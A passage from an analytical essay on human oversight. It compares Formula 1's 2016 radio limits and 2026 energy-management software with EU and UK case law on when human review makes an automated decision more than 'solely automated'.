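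In March 2016 the FIA brought in wider restrictions, which listed what teams could say instead of what they couldn't. It warned that it would probably treat any other message as a breach, whether sent by radio or shown on a pit board, the sign a team holds up beside the track. Under the list, which RaceFans published, an engineer could give a driver his lap and sector times but not advise him on how to improve them. He could remind the driver to match the car's settings to the tyres fitted, but not help him understand how the tyres were performing. He could recommend a default setting to work around a failed sensor, but not a setting that made the car faster. He could mention a critical fault only if failure was "imminent and potentially terminal". After complaints, the FIA relaxed the rules in the hour before the season's first race to let teams discuss pit stop timing and tyre choice, according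 to Autosport's *FIA eases Formula 1 radio limits with immediate effect*.

The FIA also restricted the dashboard, so it could not replace the engineer. In *Good to talk?* (2016), Whiting said the dashboard could show live information and warnings of critical problems but no predictions. For instance, a driver could see how much fuel he had used, but not instructions on what to do about it.

Radio was much easier to police than software. Eight or nine people listened to every message live. Coded messages were harder to police, and Whiting admitted that there was no clear way to identify them. If a message seemed odd, his staff could check the car's data to see whether the driver then changed a switch, and watch for the same change after the same phrase at the next race. They also had a camera on the pit boards, in case a team used the colour of the numbers as a code.

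### A wrong setting in Baku

At the European Grand Prix in Baku on 19 June 2016, Mercedes started both its cars with a wrongly configured engine mode. In *Toto Wolff Q&A*, the team's motorsport chief blamed the error on a "messy Friday" of practice. When the engines began to lose power, the team asked the FIA what it could tell the drivers. Mercedes could tell Lewis Hamilton, the world champion, that a switch was in the wrong position, but not which one.

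Hamilton said his steering wheel had 16 engine positions, each with another 20 positions within it, according to Sky Sports' *Lewis Hamilton says his Baku race felt 'dangerous' due to radio ban* (2016). Taken literally, that is 320 combinations, and he searched them on a street circuit where cars reached 220 miles an hour. He looked for something he had done wrong and found nothing, because the team had chosen the setting before the start. He called this "dangerous" because he spent much of each lap looking at the wheel instead of the road.

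Hamilton's teammate, Nico Rosberg, fixed the same problem in half a lap. Rosberg had just changed a setting when the team told him his mode was wrong, so he could guess that he should change it back. Hamilton's trouble lasted about 12 laps, and he finished fifth. The difference is little evidence of which driver knew his car better. One Mercedes engineer said in Wheels24's *Merc engineers on Hamilton Baku drama* that even the engineers "needed a couple of laps" to understand the fault, and Wolff thought more practice in the simulator would not have helped.

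It is unclear how much time Hamilton lost. Wolff's first estimate was 0.2 seconds a lap, or 2.4 seconds over 12 laps. Hamilton later put the total at 13 to 15 seconds, and ESPN's *Lewis Hamilton* reported that he was losing up to two seconds a lap to Rosberg. Part of the gap between these figures may be time he lost to distraction rather than lack of power.

### Brakes in Austria and a gearbox at Silverstone

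At the next race, in Austria, Sergio Perez was running eighth when his brakes failed near the end and he crashed. Bob Fernley, deputy head of his team, Force India, said race control had told the team not to warn its drivers that their brakes were critical, according to Autosport's *Force India calls for F1 radio limits rethink after Perez's crash*. The crash is weak evidence that the limits put a driver in danger, although it became the standard example. Fernley answered "Nope, nothing" when asked in F1i's *Force India at a loss over failures* whether there had been any warning of the failure. Perez said in F1i's *Austria brake issues 'a lesson' for Force India* that the brake disc broke in a part the team didn't measure. Fernley thought a message would probably have made no difference to Perez.

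It is still troubling that the team believed it had to keep quiet. Pat Symonds of Williams called the situation "negligent" in F1i's *Symonds calls radio rules 'ridiculous and negligent'* (2016), and said his own team would tell a driver in that position to stop and accept any penalty. TNT Sports' *FIA won't budge on F1 radio restrictions* reported that the FIA refused to relax the limits. Autosport understood that the FIA feared teams would use safety as a pretext to pass on other advice.

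A week later, on 10 July, Rosberg was second late in the British Grand Prix at Silverstone when his gearbox began to fail. His engineer told him which default settings to select, then told him to avoid seventh gear. Rosberg asked whether that meant shifting through it, and the engineer said yes, according to Pitpass' *Rosberg handed 10s time penalty* (2016).

The stewards, who judge breaches at each race, added ten seconds to Rosberg's race time. They found that some of the instructions were "specifically permitted" but that the team "then went further" (FIA, 2016). In *Mercedes will not appeal Rosberg penalty* (2016), Mercedes said it had proved that a failure was about to stop the car, which made the change of settings legal. The advice about seventh gear broke the rules because it told Rosberg how to drive.

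Max Verstappen had finished 1.339 seconds behind Rosberg on the road, ESPN reported, so the penalty dropped Rosberg one place and took three points from him. Rosberg admitted that he had been on the verge of stopping. If the illegal advice kept him in the race, it earned him far more points than the penalty took away.

### Hungary and Jenson Button

*FIA revises F1 radio communication limits* explains that other teams now had reason to send a forbidden message deliberately whenever staying silent would lose them more than ten seconds. So on 20 July, four days before the Hungarian Grand Prix, Whiting tightened the rules. Under the new directive, which RaceFans (2016) printed, a team that told a driver about a problem had to include an "irreversible instruction" to come into the pits or retire. Only damage to the bodywork was exempt. If the team recommended default settings after a sensor failed,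 it had to satisfy the FIA that those settings made the car no faster than before the failure. However, the directive lifted the limits in the pit lane, so engineers could now explain a fix there.

Early in the race, McLaren's Jenson Button reported that his brake pedal was going to the floor. The team told him not to change gear, according to RaceFans, and diagnosed a failed sensor. Autosport's *Jenson Button furious over radio rules after Hungarian GP penalty* reported that the team also told him about a switch change to solve the problem. He came into the pits, as the new directive required after technical advice, but the stewards still gave him a drive-through penalty, an extra trip through the pit lane at restricted speed. The FIA (2016) decision is timed 14:34 and lists the offence at 14:11. Its one-sentence reason was that McLaren gave instructions the directive did not permit "whilst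 the car was on the track". The decision doesn't explain why the exemption for failed sensors did not apply.

The fault had already dropped Button from ninth to last, according to Motorsport Week (Autosport reported that he fell from eighth). The Checkered Flag (2016) reported that he later retired with an oil leak, so the penalty probably made no difference to his result. He objected to the principle, saying, "So by avoiding an accident, I got a penalty."

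### The reversal of 28 July

Four days later the Strategy Group, where the FIA, six teams and the sport's commercial rights holder discussed the rules, met in Geneva. The rights holder was the business run by Bernie Ecclestone, which sold the television coverage. The FIA then announced that it would take "a more liberal approach" to Article 27.1, "at the request of the teams and commercial rights holder", according to RaceFans (2016). Motorsport Week (2016) pointed out that the FIA could drop the limits without a vote of its world council because they existed only in Whiting's directives. The sentence about driving alone and unaided did not change, although almost any technical advice had breached it in March and almost none did by the end of July.

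The FIA's stated reason was "improved content for fans and spectators", not safety. In a bargain much like the one in 2003, teams could speak freely on the radio but had to give the rights holder unrestricted access to their messages whenever their cars were out of the garage. *F1 clarifies team radio messages now largely "unrestricted"* reports that teams lost the privacy button they had used to keep conversations from broadcasters.

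Limits remained only from the start of the formation lap, the slow lap before the race, until the race began. During that time teams could still send a few kinds of message, such as a warning of oil on the track or of a fault that required the car to pit. The aim was to make drivers find the clutch's bite point, where it begins to grip, by themselves, according to F1Technical's *F1 stategy group postpones halo, lifts radio limitations* (2016). At all other times teams could again coach drivers, even on where to brake for a particular corner, although the FIA had set out to stop coaching in 2014.

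### In sole charge of a car built for a team

The ban on traction control had returned a job that drivers knew how to do, but the radio limits gave them one that engineers had always done. Teams had designed the cars on the assumption that somebody in the pits would read the sensors and tell the driver which of several hundred settings to use. The FIA removed the advice but left the settings, and it also restricted what the dashboard could show. In Baku, Hamilton could move every switch needed to fix his engine, but he didn't know which one to move. His engineers worked it out but were not allowed to tell him. The rule gave the driver more formal control while making him less able to cope when something went wrong.

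The limits also had defenders, including some drivers. Whiting said the FIA had received "many, many complaints" from viewers who were fed up with hearing engineers help drivers. In *Mixed reactions as FIA introduces revised radio rules* (2016), Rosberg recalled fans saying that drivers were "like puppets", and said the limits made the job more challenging, "which is good". Romain Grosjean of the Haas team didn't want to study a 2,000-page manual, but thought it fair that a driver who couldn't solve a problem should have to pit for advice.

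Sebastian Vettel of Ferrari agreed about the struggle, but he called the radio rules "a joke" and wanted teams to be free to say what they liked. He had watched the Silverstone race afterwards and enjoyed hearing a driver and his team panic, because it put a human element into a very technical sport. His views were consistent, because the panic he enjoyed was a conversation between driver and engineer, and the stewards had penalised part of it.

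The best argument for the limits was that they might have led teams to build simpler cars. Keith Collantine of RaceFans argued that teams decide how complicated to make their cars, so a ban on help gives them a strong incentive to build cars that a driver can manage alone. After Baku, Wolff also saw a choice between simpler cars and freer radio, and he preferred freer radio. Teams could not redesign a car between two races, but they had known since September 2014 that the FIA meant to restrict technical messages. The strict limits lasted eleven races, too few to show whether teams would have simplified their cars.

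## Formula 1 in 2026: software that decides when the car has power

Since 2026, Formula 1 cars have drawn almost half their power from a battery that cannot supply it for a whole lap, so software plans where to use the energy and where to recover it, and revises the plan while the car is moving. The rules still required drivers to drive "alone and unaided" at the Belgian Grand Prix in July 2026, where drivers from two leading teams lost time on the straights. Their engineers could not fully explain the loss at the time.

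### A battery too small for the lap

Under the 2026 rules the combustion engine produces about 400 kilowatts and the electric motor up to 350, a split of roughly 53 to 47, according to *F1 agrees gradual engine rule changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026). The motor also recharges the battery when the car brakes, but on some circuits braking doesn't recover enough energy. On those circuits the car also recharges on the straights, with the motor acting as a generator against the engine while the driver holds the accelerator flat. Frontstretch's *SlipStream Saturdays* (2026) explains that this "super clipping" is why the engine note drops towards the end of a long straight.

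In April the FIA (2026) and the teams agreed to cut the energy a car may recover on a qualifying lap from 8 megajoules to 7. At 350 kilowatts the motor uses 7 megajoules in 20 seconds, and the fastest qualifying lap at Spa-Francorchamps in Belgium took 104 seconds. Once the charge is gone, the car's power roughly halves, according to Ars Technica's *Here's how F1 is tweaking its hybrid systems* (2026). Energy used when leaving a corner usually gains more time than the same energy used at the end of the straight, because the car carries the extra speed for longer. Even a small change in where the car uses its energy can therefore change the lap time.

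Teams simulate laps before a race weekend and load a plan into the car, which the software adapts on the track. Autosport's *Should the algorithms in F1 power units be banned?* describes algorithms that learn from lap to lap and within a lap. If the car departs from the ideal plan, they calculate a new one for the rest of the lap. For example, if a driver attacks a corner too hard and loses more speed than expected, the motor uses extra energy to get the car going again, which leaves less for a later straight. A stronger headwind can also upset the plan by keeping the car on a straight for longer, as The Race's *Why F1's AI engines are tripping teams up so much* points out. The Race calls this AI, while Autosport says it isn't AI as most people know it. Teams used such algorithms before 2026, but they mattered less when the electric motor was weaker.

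The driver still steers, brakes, changes gear and works the accelerator. The FIA's technical regulations, *Section C* (2026), require that pressing the pedal further always request more torque at a given engine speed, and that the engine respond within 50 milliseconds. But the software saves energy by lowering a ceiling on what the driver can request. The regulations limit how fast this ceiling may fall, in most cases to 50 or 100 kilowatts in any second, depending on the circuit. While the ceiling is lowered, the driver can generally raise it only by pressing a button called Boost.

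The driver is therefore on the loop for energy rather than in it. The software spends and recovers charge without his approval, and he can intervene only by using Boost or changing how he drives. These options did little for McLaren's Lando Norris, the reigning champion, at the Japanese Grand Prix in March. The battery's power carried him past Lewis Hamilton when Norris didn't want to overtake, then ran out, and Hamilton passed him again. Norris said in F1i's *Brundle suggests F1’s new-era cars may be illegal by design* that he had to lift off the accelerator at a fast corner to avoid hitting Hamilton. When he pressed it again, the unwanted electric power returned. He could have prevented that only by staying off the accelerator in the middle of a race.

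### Qualifying at Spa

Spa has long straights and few places to brake hard, so it is among the worst circuits for these cars. In qualifying on 18 July, Oscar Piastri was two tenths of a second slower than his teammate Norris. Autosport's *Why F1 drivers are being beaten by their own power units* reports that he lost almost all of that time on the run to the final chicane. The two cars had virtually identical power unit settings. McLaren's team principal, Andrea Stella, said the loss had "nothing to do with Oscar's driving", and that Piastri could have gone one to two tenths faster if the power unit had behaved as the team expected.

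Stella could not say why it hadn't. Medland (2026) reported in *Learning on the fly* that his engineers were still discussing the cause when he left them to speak to reporters. Autosport suggested that Piastri had missed much of Friday's practice because of a hydraulic leak, which left the software with less data to learn from. He had also run wide into gravel on his first lap of the final session, which may have hurt his second lap too by changing how the power unit behaved.

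George Russell's problem at Mercedes was larger. His best lap was 0.508 seconds slower than his teammate Kimi Antonelli's, according to the times in Mercedes' *Race Report*. PlanetF1's *Mercedes confirms initial George Russell findings after Belgian GP investigation* reported that the team first suspected his driving style, but the problem remained after he changed it. Russell had spent most of Friday and Saturday thinking about how early to reach full throttle and which gears to use, because the data suggested he was losing speed there. He later said in Medland's *Relief for Russell as Mercedes identifies incorrect calibration* (2026) that the effort had been "kind of for nothing".

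He was only partly right. After the race, Mercedes' team principal, Toto Wolff, said the team had found something on the engine that gave Russell more energy at the start of the lap and less at the end. Wolff estimated that this lost Russell 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, about half the gap to Antonelli, and thought driving style also had an effect. Mercedes later traced the fault to an element deep in the code. Without the fault, Russell, who qualified fourth, would have been about level with Max Verstappen in second.

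### The first lap of the race

The next day, in a separate failure, every Mercedes engine was short of energy out of the first corner, according to The Race's *Mercedes reveals power unit problem across all cars*. The Race's *Mercedes makes software fix after Spa problems* attributes the shortage on the two Mercedes cars to a software error, which made them recover less energy than planned on the way into the corner. On the way out, the motor used extra charge to supply power until the turbocharger took effect. Both drivers then reached the long Kemmel straight without the power they expected from the Boost button.

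Russell had taken Eau Rouge, the fast bend before the straight, without lifting off the throttle. This locked his car into a gradual reduction of power, and he was stuck at 308 kilometres an hour for a time. Several cars caught him on the straight, and he collided with Hamilton and retired. Antonelli had to lift at Eau Rouge because Verstappen had just overtaken him. Lifting put his car into a slightly different engine mode with a bit more power, so he could pass Verstappen again, and he went on to win. Neither Russell nor Antonelli had planned the difference in power, and Antonelli said he "had no clue" what was happening.

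Mercedes changed its software before the next race, in Hungary. Wolff said it was good that Russell's qualifying fault had shown up at Spa, because the team would have found it harder to spot in Hungary, where cars have energy to spare. If so, other drivers may have lost time to faults that nobody noticed. Russell had seen signs of his at Silverstone, the race before Spa. He said the power units had so many parameters that a team couldn't check every one.

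The Race's *How F1 drivers have become hostages to AI in 2026* reports that some teams turn off the learning functions for qualifying to avoid such surprises. If that is right, those teams prefer a predictable car to one that adapts, at least when a single lap decides their grid position.

### Whether the driver is still "alone and unaided"

Article B1.8.1 of the sporting regulations, in the FIA's *Section B* (2026), reads "The driver must drive the F1 Car alone and unaided." The 2016 wording was the same, except that it said "the car". Three races into the season, Martin Brundle, a former driver who commentates for Sky, suggested that the new cars might breach this rule. He argued that drivers should have no surprises from "a self-learning car" and that power should be proportional to the driver's throttle input.

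This is a weak legal argument. The FIA's technical regulations set out in detail how a car may reduce its power, so it would be odd to read one sentence in the sporting regulations as forbidding it. The radio episode also showed that the FIA largely decides what that sentence means.

"Unaided" also fits the drivers' complaint less well than "alone", because they were complaining more about interference than about help. Traction control helped drivers use the power they had asked for, but Norris's car sped up when he was trying to hold it back, and Russell's ran short of power when he needed it.

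Their best argument is about the purpose of the contest. Piastri called it "a pretty crap way of going racing" when computers "behaving or misbehaving" decide qualifying. Norris said doing well partly meant "hoping you get lucky" with the power unit. If one driver beats another by two tenths, spectators can't tell whether he drove better or his car deployed its energy better, and at Spa even the teams couldn't always tell.

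In the April agreement, the FIA also added an automatic aid of its own, which detects when a car is accelerating unusually slowly just after the driver releases the clutch. The car then automatically adds electric power to reach a minimum acceleration, and flashes its lights to warn the drivers behind. The FIA planned to test the system in Miami before adopting it. The system is meant to prevent crashes on the grid, and the FIA said it would bring no sporting advantage. It is meant only to rescue a bad start, unlike the launch control of 2001, which was meant to produce a perfect one. But a driver who gets the clutch wrong would still lose less than he would without it, so the FIA has accepted some help for drivers where it thinks safety requires it.

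### The FIA's defence

Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's director for single-seater racing, called the drivers' comments "understandable" and agreed that the system was more complicated than the FIA would like. But he rejected giving drivers full control of the electric power through a button. He said they would use all of it when leaving corners and run out even earlier on the straights, which would worsen the sudden drops in speed that people already complain about.

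He also pointed to the limits on how much energy a car may use and recover. The FIA introduced these partly to stop teams from building ever larger batteries, which would make the cars heavy. A driver in full control would have to stay within all these limits while racing. "I don't think humans can rationally control all of these parameters," Tombazis said.

This is a good answer to Brundle. If power always followed the throttle, the battery would soon be empty, and cars with charge would close very quickly on cars without it. Autosport's *How driver talent still makes a big difference under F1 2026 rules* explains that software has to taper the electric power so that it doesn't run out suddenly, for safety as well as speed. Tombazis's argument is a weaker answer to Piastri, who objected to being surprised. Software could taper the power according to a fixed plan, and the car would then do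 the same thing at the same place on every lap. Tombazis's argument shows why software should manage the energy, but not why it has to learn and change the plan during qualifying.

Letting the software adapt is useful because wind and grip change and no driver repeats a lap exactly, so a fixed plan would sometimes waste energy or use it up too soon. But Medland describes drivers who adjust to what the power unit did on one lap, then find on the next that the software has adjusted too. These adjustments also affect braking. Stella said that if the car recovers extra energy before a corner, it can arrive 10 kilometres an hour slower, which changes where the driver should brake.

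### Do the best drivers still win?

Neil Houldey, McLaren's technical director for engineering, thinks they do. He told Autosport that Piastri did lose a couple of tenths of a second at Spa because of a different deployment schedule, but that such losses even out over a season. In his view the cars now reward discipline more than aggression, and driving them is "more of a thinking game". A driver has to get his speed through the corners right and also use the throttle so that it leaves enough energy for the straights.

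The figures from Spa partly support him. If the software fault slowed Russell by 0.25 seconds, Antonelli would still have been about a quarter of a second faster without it, probably in part because he drove in a way that better suited these engines. Managing energy takes skill, even if drivers enjoy other skills more.

Persistent faults will not even out, though random losses may well do so. The fault in Russell's code affected only his side of the garage, and it may have slowed him at more than one race. He lost points by retiring on the first lap, and later luck won't necessarily make up for them. Charles Leclerc of Ferrari also described days when he couldn't understand why he was losing so much on the straights. A new skill is hard to learn when the same action produces different results. Houldey may be right about who will finish the season on top but wrong about how fairly a single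 qualifying session ranks two teammates.

### The changes for 2027 and 2028

On 23 June, before the race at Spa, the FIA's World Motor Sport Council ratified a shift towards combustion power. In 2027 the engine's output will rise from 400 to 420 kilowatts, and the electric motor's normal maximum will fall from 350 to 300. In 2028 the engine's output will rise to 450. The aim, according to the FIA's *Agreement reached on proposed regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026), is to make qualifying "more flat-out" without harming the racing.

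The electric share is also the share of full power that a car loses when its battery runs out:

| Rules | Combustion power | Electric power | Share lost with an empty battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 400 kW | 350 kW | 47% |
| 2027 | 420 kW | 300 kW | 42% |
| 2028 | 450 kW | 300 kW | 40% |
| FIA proposal that teams rejected | 400 kW | 200 kW | 33% |

The last row shows the FIA's 2025 proposal to limit electric power to 200 kilowatts, according to Valantine in *FIA reveals rejected F1 2026 power cut proposal*. The row assumes the combustion engine would have stayed at 400 kilowatts. The teams chose to keep the higher electric limit, so they share responsibility for the complexity their drivers now complain about.

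Tombazis expects the agreed changes to be "a step better" but not to eliminate the problem. In The Race's *Why F1 can't ban algorithms that drivers hate*, Piastri also says he doesn't expect it to go away, though he hopes it will ease as manufacturers understand the engines better. McLaren, which buys its engines from Mercedes, only began to receive the tools to simulate them properly around the tenth race of 2026, so some of the trouble probably came from inexperience. *FIA scraps removal of F1 power unit rule change* (Coop, 2026) reports that in October the FIA also extended an extra allowance of engine components to 2027 and 2028. This affects how many parts a team may use but doesn't change how the software behaves.

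### A simpler task or a ban on the software

Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the driver clearly has fitting intentions, and nothing at Spa suggests he lacks self-control. He has some causal power, because his driving affects how the car uses its energy, but he can't reliably stop the software from using it. He most lacks epistemic access, because he often doesn't know what the software will do next, or whether he or the software caused a loss of speed. The engineers at Spa were free to talk to their drivers but didn't know the answer either, whereas Hamilton's engineers in Baku in 2016 knew which switch he needed but were not allowed to tell him.

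Full manual control would give the driver more causal power, but he would have to track the battery's charge and several energy limits while driving at 300 kilometres an hour. He would be in charge of a system he had little time to understand, much as Hamilton was under the radio limits.

A narrower ban, on learning and replanning during a session, would help more. Drivers could expect the same power at the same place on each lap and choose their braking points to suit. If some teams already switch the learning off for qualifying, such a ban should be practical there. The FIA would have to define learning in a way its inspectors could check, which it struggled to do with traction control. The ban would not prevent some of the faults at Spa. Russell described his as wrongly calibrated numbers, and Mercedes blamed the first lap on a software error. A car with a fixed plan can have either fault,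 although engineers might find it sooner if the car behaved the same way each time.

Simplifying the task would deal with more of the problem. With less electric power, or more energy to supply it, a wrong plan would lose less time and the driver would have less to work out. The FIA's 200-kilowatt proposal would have simplified the task much more than the changes for 2028, which still leave 40 percent of the car's power dependent on the battery. Even with a simpler power unit, Norris would have needed a control to cancel the electric power he didn't want in Japan while keeping his foot on the accelerator.

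## European data protection law: decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits the decisions a machine may make about a person on its own. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation can escape it by adding a human to the process. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out when that human's involvement is real.

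### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The provision is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is a prohibition, which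 applies even if nobody invokes it.

A human reviewer can therefore matter at two times, as *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out. A reviewer who takes part before the decision may keep it from being solely automated, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. If software has lawfully decided alone, having a reviewer reconsider the case afterwards is one of the protections the law gives the person affected.

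Suppose a lender's software refuses loans by itself. The lender must qualify for one of the exceptions, tell applicants that the decision is automated, give them meaningful information about the logic and deal with their challenges. If it pays a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal, and that legally counts as human involvement, these duties may no longer apply, even though the lender refuses the same people. The GDPR's general rules, such as the duty to keep data accurate, would still apply. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside Article 22 because a human has some part in the decision.

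Europe's data protection regulators tried to close this loophole in guidelines that they last revised in February 2018. Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless a human had a meaningful part in it. Symbolic involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements resemble two of the conditions for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. But a reviewer can formally have both and never use them, so a court also needs evidence of what happened in practice.

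### SCHUFA and the lenders who followed its scores

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

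If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the refusal to OQ. SCHUFA had not made the decision, and the lender that made it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

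On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It warned that treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

This reasoning let the court avoid deciding whether anyone at the bank had properly reviewed OQ's application. The court treated SCHUFA's earlier calculation of the score as the decision, and everyone agreed that software alone did that calculation. A loan officer's later involvement could not make the calculation less automated. The officer's behaviour mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected the applicant.

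There was little evidence on that point. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU relied on this description, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes. The judgment contains no figures for how often lenders departed from a score. This is normal in such proceedings, because the national court establishes the facts and the CJEU interprets the law.

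As with the Spanish police, a loan officer's agreement with the score in almost all cases doesn't by itself prove carelessness, even if it makes the oversight look ceremonial. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether loan officers were careless, because it asked how far the outcome depended on the score, not whether the score was right. That test is a sensible way to decide who owes the applicant an explanation, but it is much less useful for finding out whether loan officers catch SCHUFA's mistakes.

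The ruling also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores. If they treated the score as one consideration among many and often lent to people with low scores, calculating it might not count as a decision. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It did not ban scoring, but a score that counts as a decision must fall under one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had "serious doubts" that German law, which regulates how lenders may use scores, was enough to authorise SCHUFA to produce them.

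### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had directly examined what human reviewers did. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently deactivated their accounts. Three of them received messages that gave no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber denied that software had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company said its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. If this was accurate, the humans in the loop had a duty to investigate. The lower court accepted Uber's argument about human review, but the appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers'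 chambers.

For the three drivers who had received no details, the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its staff in Krakow had, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the case. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and talked with them before deciding.

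The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The ruling rests largely on what Uber failed to show. This doesn't prove that the reviewers did nothing, since Uber may have had careful staff and described their work badly. But it is reasonable to expect the company to produce the evidence, because a driver can't see what happens in an office in Krakow. Uber could have reported how many flagged drivers its staff had cleared, and tested whether those staff caught the software's errors.

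The interview is weak evidence of that, because it shows that someone spoke to the driver but not that the driver's answers could have changed the result. A company could respond to the ruling by adding a short scripted call before each deactivation. Still, even in a short call, a reviewer can learn something that isn't in the software's data, such as why a driver took a route that looked fraudulent.

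The drivers also won access to information about the decisions because the court found that the decisions were solely automated. It read the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic as applying only to such decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading and points out that Austria's regulator had granted a request in 2020 about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, drivers have a right to the information only if the human review was empty, but they may need the information to prove that. In October 2023 Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply with the court's orders, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound.

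In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for decisions in which no human took part. It acted after a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, explains that software alone had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies included human reviews and announced an appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

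The CNIL's notice does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, the kind Uber had defended in Amsterdam by citing its risk team. A regulator can more easily show that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it badly.

Human review is hardly practical for some decisions. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* records the claim, made in a collective action, that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who gets the ride. Nobody could seriously examine each of those decisions in the time a passenger is willing to wait. If the claim succeeds, Uber will need an exception or a different system rather than more reviewers.

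### Polish clerks with the power to disagree

Uber couldn't show what its reviewers had done. In Poland's job centres, clerks clearly could change the profile that the computer had assigned to an unemployed person, but they rarely did.

One explanation is automation bias, another is that the clerks usually agreed for good reason, and a third is that the rules made changes difficult. Each would call for a different remedy. Training might help a clerk who trusts the computer too much, but not one who sees a mistake and can't easily correct it.

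The case also shows how the two rulings differ. A court following the CJEU would ask how strongly the profile determined the help people received, and might find that the decision was automated even if every clerk had been conscientious. The Amsterdam court's reasoning would lead it to ask what the clerks did before accepting a profile. A job centre that documented long interviews could therefore pass the Amsterdam test but fail the CJEU's if those interviews almost never changed anything.

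### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The UK statute therefore includes the principle that token review doesn't count, which in the EU comes from guidelines and court rulings.

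The same Act made automated decisions easier to justify. When it was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained that it would let organisations automate significant decisions as long as people could make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones (2025) objected in the House of Lords that the general prohibition would survive only for decisions using sensitive data, such as race, religion or health. Decisions based on someone's postcode, nationality or sex would have weaker protection. He also complained that individuals would have to enforce their rights, when companies should have to show why automation was permissible.

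The change weakens the incentive to employ a ceremonial reviewer. In the EU, such a reviewer could make a prohibited decision look lawful. Most automated decisions are lawful in the UK, so a company there gains less by pretending that a human made them, although it could still avoid the safeguards by doing so. The UK approach also moves much of the human's work from before the decision to after it.

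That works only if people ask for a review. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. In Michigan, benefit claimants could respond to the state's fraud questionnaires, but many never saw them.

It is also unclear how much a reviewer in the UK has to do. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that "human input needs to be meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues complain that organisations rarely make clear how they will achieve this. Ministers can define by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, and Computer Weekly warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions on technologies that a human in the loop can't practicably influence.

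In its report, published on 14 September 2026, the committee rejected a human's "mere presence" as sufficient. It argued that reviewers should have enough information and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This standard requires more than the authority to disagree. A reviewer who reads the software's recommendation first and then looks for reasons to support it would not meet it. The committee also called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

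*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) builds on the committee's finding. Tom Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at the UK's culture department but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. He argues that an arrangement that fails any of them may hide the fact that the machine is deciding.

He treats control as a property of the whole arrangement. It depends on whether the reviewer gets the right information, has time to act on it and is technically able to intervene. An override button provides little control if reviewers don't understand it or can't press it in time. Reviewers also need the authority to disagree in practice, since an organisation can discourage overrides without forbidding them.

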